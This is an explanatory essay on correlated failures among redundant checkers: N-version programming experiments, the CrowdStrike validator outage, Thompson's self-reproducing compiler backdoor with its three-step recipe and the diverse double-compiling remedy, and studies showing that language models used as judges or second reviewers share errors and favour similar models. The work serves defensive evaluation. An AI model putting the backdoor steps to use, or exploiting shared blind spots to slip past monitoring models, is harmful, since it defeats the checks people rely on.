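In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Some engineers of aircraft and railways hoped that *r* would be close to 0 for programs written this way. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that software won't necessarily benefit in the same way, because its failures come from mistakes in design. Some advocates also wanted to use a second version for testing. If both programs gave the same output, testers would assume it was right instead of calculating the answer themselves.

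*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and report that decision along with 240 intermediate yes-or-no results. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

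Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected.

Program 20 failed on every input on which program 8 failed. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, the highest possible for two programs with those failure rates.

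Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had corrected and another research team had already used.

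The researchers later reported that a majority vote of three separate versions still reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million to about 40. If the versions had the same individual failure rates but their failures were uncorrelated, the rate would have been about 1 per million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, tested too little and chosen too small a problem. Their own study of six flight-control programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

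Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment and that the students had already tested their own programs. The programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates, although some of those studies may have used harder inputs. On the identical faults, they reply that a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs for the same input. The UCLA team had counted faults without testing statistically whether failures coincided.

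The reply is convincing on that point. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The objection about scale is fairer, because Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines and they limit their conclusion to the problem they tested.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a majority failure even when the failed programs gave different wrong answers. A voter could detect the disagreement and withhold the output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when it should has also failed. The objection is even weaker for security tools that can only answer "safe" or "vulnerable", because two tools that are wrong about the same function must give the same wrong answer.

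*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Its 48 programs produced 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Some pairs often failed together even though they were written by different agents or in different programming languages. Combining versions still improved reliability on average, as it had in 1986.

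Testing can't establish whether two programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

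### CrowdStrike's validator and the 21st value

Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes as each other while working from a sound specification. In July 2024, a checker at the security company CrowdStrike failed because it relied on an incorrect file. The company then sent out a faulty update that put more than 8 million Windows computers into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

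This was a validation failure in a security product, not a wrong verdict by a learned model. CrowdStrike's sensor, the program that watches a customer's computer for attacks, contains machine-learning models, but the update consisted of matching rules written by engineers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from the models. An ordinary program, the Content Validator, had checked and approved the rules.

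In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Each rule compares a list of values describing activity on the computer with a list of patterns. A definitions file listed 21 values for rules of this type, but the code in CrowdStrike's sensor supplied only 20.

The validator compared updates with the definitions file. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which checked the 21st value against a specific pattern. The definitions file allowed a 21st value, so the validator passed the update. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. The sensor runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so this read crashed the whole computer.

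The 12 automated test cases, the stress test, and the first rules that CrowdStrike released to customers had all passed earlier. They all used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never needed the missing value and none of them could have exposed the fault.

The validator compared the update with the definitions correctly, although CrowdStrike calls the validator's mistake a logic error. If another company had written a second validator in another language from the same definitions file, it would have accepted the update too.

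The company made several changes, some of which were still under way when it published its analysis on August 6:

- A check at the time of building the sensor now verifies the number of values that the code supplies for each type of rule.
- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the corrected code supplies all 21 values.
- Automated tests use a specific pattern in every position, and CrowdStrike tests every new set of rules instead of relying on a test of the first one.
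- The validator first blocked specific patterns in the 21st position. CrowdStrike planned to add a general check against the number of values actually supplied by August 19.
- Updates go to a small group of machines before wider release, and customers have more control over when they receive them.

Checking the length of the list protects the computer even if the definitions file is wrong again. Releasing updates in stages guards against a wider range of mistakes, because it tests what the update does on real machines and doesn't depend on the company's files being right. A few customers' computers may still crash, but CrowdStrike can stop the release before it reaches the rest.

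### Thompson's compiler

Running the real software is a good check only if the tools that built it are trustworthy. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that the computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson's Turing Award lecture, explained how a compiler could hide an attack from everyone who reads the source.

His example was the compiler for the C programming language, which is itself written in C. Programmers use the existing compiler to build the next version, so a binary can pass on information that is no longer in the source. Thompson illustrates this with the symbol `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab character. The first time, the programmer has to write in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11. After building and installing that version, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself.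 The number 11 then survives only in the binary, which supplies it whenever someone rebuilds the compiler.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes the source of the login program and makes the finished program accept a password known to the attacker.
2. Add more code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new binary.
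3. Build and install this compiler, then delete both additions from its source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack, but rebuilding the compiler puts the attack back. Thompson concludes that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

A corrupted compiler can also change the checking tools built with it, so those tools can't be trusted to find the attack. In his demonstration, Thompson also subverted the disassembler, a program that displays machine code in readable form, so that it concealed the change. Modern compilers insert a sanitizer's checks into the program under test, and a corrupted compiler could leave some of them out. Everyone who used that compiler would then get the same clean result.

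Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. A bug in his code made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group rebuilt it. The group noticed the growth and broke the self-copying part while experimenting, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found. In 2015, attackers used a tampered copy of Apple's development software to get malicious code into an estimated 4,000 or more iPhone and iPad apps.

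### Compiling twice with a different compiler

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) develops a remedy that Henry Spencer briefly suggested in 1998. It uses a second compiler, *T*, to test whether a suspect compiler's binary, *A*, corresponds to its published source, *s*.

1. Use *A* to compile *s*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the build isn't repeatable, and someone has to fix that before going further. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.
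2. Use *T* to compile *s*, which produces a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes will normally differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way.
3. Use *B* to compile *s*, which produces *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* contains no hidden code, *A* and *B* are the same program in different machine code, so they should give the same output for the same input. *A* turned *s* into *A* in step 1, so *C*, which is *B*'s output from *s*, should be identical to *A*. If *A* does contain hidden code, *C* won't match it, because *A* wasn't used to produce *C* and so couldn't insert the code.

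This version works for compilers that build themselves. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends it to a compiler built by a different compiler, called its parent. *T* compiles the parent's source, and the resulting parent compiler then compiles *s*.

The trusted compiler *T* only has to understand the language in which *s* is written and be free of hidden code that affects this particular test. It can be slow, have bugs, or even contain an attack on some other program. A bug in *T* that affects the result will usually cause a mismatch, which someone can investigate. A mismatch doesn't prove that *A* is malicious, because such a bug or a date stored in the file can also cause one. A match is much stronger evidence, because a false match would require *T* to contain the same hidden attack. The defender can also choose *T* after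 the attacker has acted, or use several different compilers.

The main danger is that the compiler being checked, *A*, and the compiler used to check it, *T*, share an ancestor. If someone once used *A* to build *T*, *A* could have inserted the attack into *T*. An old version of *A* is a weak choice for *T* for the same reason. Wheeler prefers an unrelated compiler, ideally one that is older than *A*, comes from original media and runs on a different kind of computer.

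A test of the GNU Mes compiler shows that several checks may not be independent. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux-based systems with three major versions of the GCC compiler and got identical binaries each time. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler welcomes the result but says it adds only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common. The developers later repeated the test with an unrelated compiler, tcc, but gave few details.

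A perfect match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If *s* itself contains a backdoor, both compilers will translate it and the binaries will still match. People still have to read the source, but they can now rely on it to represent what is in the binary.

### Which shared parts matter

A shared compiler is a serious risk mainly when an attacker may have tampered with it, and an unrelated compiler can reveal the tampering. A shared specification is harder to deal with, because an error in it can cause wrong results in checkers that have no code, compiler or programmer in common.

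Suppose a company's design document says that every request to the payroll server first passes through a gateway that checks the user's identity. One team builds a scanner that relies on this statement, another team separately builds a checker that does too, and both tools report that the server is safe. But an old network address, missing from the document, leads straight to the server. A third checker based on the document would make the same mistake. A tester could show that all three are wrong by using the old address to retrieve the payroll file.

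Separate specifications can help if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that produced two independent specifications in a formal language. The researchers compared them mathematically and fixed the faults they found before anyone wrote the programs. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all, so any misunderstanding that person had of the task could have ended up in all three.

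## Models that check other models

A second language model used to check an AI tool's verdicts can make the same mistakes as the tool, even if the two share no code or specification, because they were trained on much of the same text. One may even be derived from the other. Researchers have measured the rate of shared mistakes mainly on exam questions, and much less on security work.

### How models come to share errors

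Developers train language models on large parts of the public web. If many programming tutorials wrongly claim that a homemade filter stops SQL injection, models from several companies can learn to label code with such a filter as safe. The models can also all miss a type of flaw that people rarely discuss online.

Two models are more closely linked if they share a base model. Building a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers take an existing one and train it further, which can leave its old mistakes in place. A product's name may say little about which models it is built on. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called VulnLens. In its main version, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 describes what each function does, and a classifier processes the code and the descriptions using a version of Alibaba's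 Qwen that DeepSeek trained further. VulnLens therefore depends on models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and the new model learns to imitate that text whether or not it is right. Preference training, in which a developer rewards the kinds of replies that human raters like, may also give unrelated models similar habits, such as flagging code when in doubt.

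In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that models make similar errors because of shared web data, preference training and similar architecture, but doesn't test which of these matters most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that vendors evaluate their models on the same test suites, and says that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent.

### Agreement on wrong answers

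*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one run by Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairings.

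For each pair of models on the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Each question on Helm has three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33%, but the average was 60%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

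A regression estimated the separate effects of developer, architecture and accuracy on how often two models agree on wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where architecture was often unknown, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. By the regression's coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On all three datasets, more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the regression accounted for who made them.

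Part of this trend may come from the questions, because as models improve, more of their remaining errors are on questions that are hard or ambiguous for all of them. Mistakes in the answer key would also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer would then appear to share an error.

This measure doesn't work for a tool that answers only "vulnerable" or "safe", since two such tools always agree when both are wrong. A buyer of security tools needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case.

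### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

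The expected agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For yes-or-no verdicts and accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, it is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Suppose two models each judge 1,000 functions and are right about 900. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 810 functions and both wrong on about 10, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, then

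κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

They are then both wrong on 55 functions instead of 10. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

The full measure also counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give each answer when these are available. A model that puts "vulnerable" at 51% hardly differs from one that puts it at 49%, even though they give opposite verdicts.

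Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of widely used models become more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with the result of Kim and colleagues. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore reduce the checker's errors but increase the proportion of them that the tool also makes.

### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of that correlation arises because models similar to a judge can also be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

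In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, even if it has no preference for familiar writing. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer or with the same architecture. A vendor that uses a similar model to judge its scanner's findings will probably overestimate the scanner's precision.

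*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses a judge from a different model family to avoid bias toward related models. Its researchers also check by hand every finding the judge accepts and a sample of those it rejects. The manual check is the more dependable precaution, because Goel and colleagues found that judges favored similar models even from other families. But a related model may score higher because its output is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work that used tasks with verifiable answers to distinguish these cases from bias.

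Spiro tested whether AI models make the same errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the estimate minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors were correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Removing the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

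These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters working independently would have perfectly correlated errors if they both answered 50% to every question. The models did share a bias, though, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

### Joint errors on security tasks

Trad and colleagues studied a task closer to a security checker's work than exam questions, résumés or forecasts. They tested several detectors on the same 526 C and C++ functions, about half of them vulnerable. VulnLens was right on 75.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 71.3% and GPT-5.5 on 68.1%. If the detectors' errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 12 functions, and adding a fourth detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would lower that number. Instead, all four were wrong on 25.

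Those 25 functions are less than 5% of the test set, so a small share of wrong labels could explain many of them. If a function is mislabeled, all four detectors would be marked wrong for judging it correctly. Some of the functions may also be impossible to judge without seeing the code that calls them.

Sometimes every model tested fails on the same real flaw. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran several models three times on four website plugins, with five different prompts. No model ever found the vulnerability in one plugin, though every model found the one in another at least once. *QuiLL* (2025) reports a similar pattern with publicly known vulnerabilities. Nearly all its models explained certain flaws correctly, but several other flaws got no correct explanation from any model.

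Even unrelated models miss more of the same flaws than they would by chance if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and two models always catch them, while each model independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each model then misses 10% of all flaws. If their misses were independent across all flaws, both models would miss 1% of them. Instead, both miss 4% of the hard flaws, which is 2% of the total. A third or fourth model helps less than its overall miss rate suggests, because the flaws that remain are mostly hard ones.

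Voting has the same limit, since no voting rule can recover knowledge that nearly all the models lack. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) combined ten models with a voting threshold of 70%. Most of the models found more vulnerabilities on their own than the combination did, but the combination was better than seven of the ten at verifying patched code. On one flaw that required specialized knowledge of file systems, only two models recognized the vulnerable version, and only two others recognized that the patched version was safe.

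*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 ordinary programming problems. Majority voting brought less than half of the improvement that would be expected if programs failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models.

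### The same model or a different one?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two kinds of reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. Claude then reviewed each piece in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation that produced it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed the same pieces with the same information.

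In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the errors and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3. Two fresh reviews by Claude did worse as a pair, leaving 86 errors that neither found.

| Pair of reviewers | Planted errors examined | Missed by both |
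|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 150 | 86 (57%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 150 | 65 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 145 | 69 (48%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 145 | 63 (43%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but chance could explain its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. The comparison used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. An automatic matcher determined which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its results by hand.

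Song also had three models from different families audit two small C libraries for security flaws. Two models given the same instructions shared 15% of their findings on average. When one model was asked to take two different points of view, such as an attacker's and a defender's, the two sets of findings had 23% in common. Nobody established which findings were real, so a low overlap could mean that the models found different flaws or raised different false alarms.

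*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports the opposite result from a preregistered experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications that covered, for example, who may read a document. A verifier then wrote tests, and the researchers ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The table gives the average share of faults that each set of tests detected over five runs.

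| Author of the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Claude, while building the service | 85.1% |
| Claude, in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in a fresh session | 85.1% |

Claude in a fresh session did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 of the faults, worse on none and equally well on 33. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens, so the result could reflect the different developer or a difference in ability or effort. Still, it shows that a checker from another company can add nothing if it is worse at the task.

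Neither experiment tests the main danger of using the same model twice, that the checker will repeat the misunderstanding behind the original verdict. All the programs that Claude wrote for Sion and April passed the hidden tests. The faults came from the researchers and from two other models, so Claude never had to find its own mistakes. In Song's experiment, Claude introduced the errors itself, but on purpose.

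*Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on mistakes they had made unintentionally. The researchers took model-written programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable and asked each model to review its own code. The models recognized 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (79%). A model can therefore often find its own flaws when asked to look. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The result also doesn't show whether a different model would have caught the other 19.

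### Patches, alerts and the scanner study

Wei and colleagues' benchmark tested patches by running exploits against the patched programs. They also asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to judge patches, and the models' verdicts matched the test results about 80% of the time. The models sometimes rejected a working patch because it looked different from the developers' own.

A model judge may still find problems that running a patch can't reveal. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 504 of 1,000 patches stopped the original bug, and a model judge then rejected 219 of those (43.5%). About a quarter of the rejections were for failing to address the root cause. Some rejections were wrong, including five in which the judge reported compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed. Running a patch and reading it produce different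 kinds of evidence, so the two checks may share fewer mistakes than two models that only read.

For security alerts, the available scores provide less evidence about shared errors. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well four models separated real attacks from false alarms, using one set of 100 alerts and another of 35. It scored each model separately, so the results don't show whether the models misjudged the same alerts. The smaller set contained only five real attacks, so even a model that caught all five could have a true miss rate of up to about 45%.

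The scanner study by Fujiyama and Shamim found that kappa was only 0.040 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for unrelated pairs, a statistically unclear difference. Kappa for the whole panel was 0.683, so the judges agreed far more than chance would produce. The small difference can mean that unrelated judges are nearly as similar as related ones, and it does not show that either kind of pair makes independent mistakes.

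The security experiments don't support a general rule that a checker from another company is better. Such a checker helped in one experiment and did worse in another, and neither experiment separated the effect of the checker's ability from that of its lineage. A buyer therefore has to test the particular pair of models.

### Measuring joint misses

Suppose a company wants a second model to examine everything its scanner examines, so that a flaw goes unnoticed only if both miss it. It can compare possible checkers as follows:

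1. Collect code with known answers, including both vulnerable and safe cases, that resembles the company's own code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) offers a model for this, with answers that come from operations and that a human security engineer confirms.
2. Run the scanner and each checker on every case, without showing the checkers the scanner's verdict or reasoning.
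3. Among the vulnerable cases, count the flaws that the scanner misses, those that each checker misses, and those that both miss.
4. Multiply the scanner's misses by the checker's misses and divide by the number of vulnerable cases. This gives the joint misses to expect if the errors were independent.
5. Discard checkers that raise too many false alarms on the safe cases, then choose the one with the fewest joint misses.

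The table gives invented results for 400 vulnerable cases, of which the scanner misses 80.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the checker misses | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 8 | 12 |
| Joint misses observed | 30 | 14 |
| Scanner's 80 misses that the checker catches | 50 | 66 |

Checker A is more accurate, but the scanner also misses most of the flaws that A misses. Pairing the scanner with checker B leaves fewer than half as many flaws unnoticed as pairing it with A, so B is the better choice. A buyer who compared only the checkers' own miss rates would choose A.

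The limit on false alarms is essential because a program that flags everything has no joint misses. Models differ widely in how readily they flag code. In *TREAT* (2025), a test framework for code models, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned toward calling code vulnerable, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned toward calling it safe. Two models that lean toward "safe" are likely to miss many of the same flaws even if they share no ancestor.

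A checker that reviews only the scanner's alarms can't catch flaws in code that the scanner labeled safe, so it needs to be evaluated differently. The buyer should count the false alarms that the checker confirms and the real flaws that it wrongly dismisses.

The test should hide the scanner's verdict from the checker, which may otherwise go along with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies this deference in models that audit code with evidence from conventional analysis tools. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), most multi-agent systems for alert triage let the agents read and write a shared record, so each agent sees the earlier steps. If the company's product works that way, the buyer should also test it with the record shared. Comparing joint errors in the two tests would show how much sharing the record adds to them.

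### How many cases this takes

Only flaws that the scanner misses can become joint misses, so the number of those flaws matters more than the size of the whole test. A test needs about 80 scanner misses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a checker that catches 60% of them and one that catches 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. That requires about 400 vulnerable cases if the scanner misses 20% of flaws, as in the example, and about 1,600 if it misses 5%.

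To find out whether two models' misses are correlated at all, the buyer needs roughly 8/*r*² vulnerable cases for the same chance of success, where *r* is the correlation. That is about 90 cases for a correlation of 0.3 and 800 for 0.1. The approximation also requires enough cases that about five joint misses would be expected if the models' misses were independent. That takes 125 cases if each model misses 20% of flaws and 2,000 if each misses 5%. Variants of one flaw don't count as separate cases.

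Most companies don't have hundreds of confirmed flaws of their own, so they may have to use a public test. AWS keeps the labels of its Deception Benchmark secret, but a buyer could still get the joint miss rate if AWS returns a false negative rate for each submission. The buyer would submit one combined set of answers, marking a sample "safe" only if both the scanner and the checker classified it as safe. The false negative rate of that submission is the share of flaws that both miss. Roughly 4,800 of the scored samples are vulnerable, so the result would be precise. But it would probably be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because AWS favored samples that several models had misjudged.

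If the company can collect only a small set, it can still apply the 3/*n* rule to the scanner's misses. A checker that catches all 30 of 30 flaws the scanner missed could still miss up to about 10% of such flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also advises remeasuring the correlation whenever either model changes, since an update can change which flaws a model misses without changing how many it misses.
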